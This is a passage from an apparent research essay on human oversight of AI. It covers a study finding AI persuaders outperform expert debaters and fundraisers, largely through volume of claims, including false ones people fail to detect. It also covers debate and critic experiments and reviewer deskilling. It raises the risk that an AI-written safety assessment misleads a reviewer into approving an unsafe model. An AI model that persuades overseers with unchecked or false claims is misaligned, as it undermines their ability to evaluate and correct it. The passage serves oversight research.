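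The strongest evidence of how persuasive AI has become comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford analysed almost 19,000 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

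AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

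People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion and donations, and a policy opinion has no right answer to score. The AI had instructions to persuade, nobody argued against it, and the participants were not asked to look for errors. A trained reviewer with time, search tools and a reason to be suspicious might do much better. But a reviewer of a long AI-written safety assessment also faces more claims than she can check, and the study suggests she should not rely on her impression of its honesty.

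When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is less reassuring for safety reviews, because a reviewer who is wrong only on the day she approves a model may still approve an unsafe one.

### A right verdict without understanding

A judge who sides with a debater because software has verified its quotation, or a fact-checker who copies the AI's label, can reach the right verdict without understanding why it is right. Such a verdict can be enough to reward a model or reject a bad answer, but not to redirect a line of research or notice that the flaw in one study also affects the next. Some researchers aim for this kind of verdict. For example, the subtitle of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* refers to conditions for "verifiability without transparency".

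None of these experiments directly measured how well people understood why an answer was right. Their main outcomes were verdicts, ratings of reviews, confidence or opinions. Khan and colleagues asked judges to explain their choices, but used the explanations to select judges and to find out why they made mistakes. Programmers working with CriticGPT had to describe bugs in writing, which requires more than a yes or no, but many of the descriptions they submitted were the critic's own comments, unchanged. Hackenburg's participants reported how much they felt they had learned, but such reports are a poor measure of understanding because false claims produced the same feeling as true ones.

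*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closest to testing whether judges understood the reasons for an answer, because it also measured their accuracy on related subtopics, which should improve if they did. That accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as a transfer of the benefit. But the p-value was 1.0, so the result is no evidence of transfer.

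In a better test, researchers would take the AI away after a person gives a verdict, then change one detail. For example, they could tell a fact-checker that the key quotation came from an outdated page and ask whether her verdict still holds. If she had copied the AI's label, she would have to guess.

Relying on AI might also make people worse at checking work by themselves, but these experiments provide little evidence either way. In the fact-checking study, the workers' unaided accuracy rose from the first round to the last, so some contact with an AI assistant did not stop them improving. But many of them had also practised without AI, and they worked for only a few hours at a time. The study did not compare people who always had an assistant with people who never did. McAleese and colleagues noted in 2024 that few long-term studies had followed oversight tools in real use.

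Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of reviewers AI help for several months, having a second group work without it, and then comparing how well both groups perform unaided. The division of work could also matter, because people who see only the cases that an AI finds difficult, as in Google DeepMind's best arrangement, get less practice with ordinary ones. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that teach raters to check better, which might prevent some of the loss of skill.
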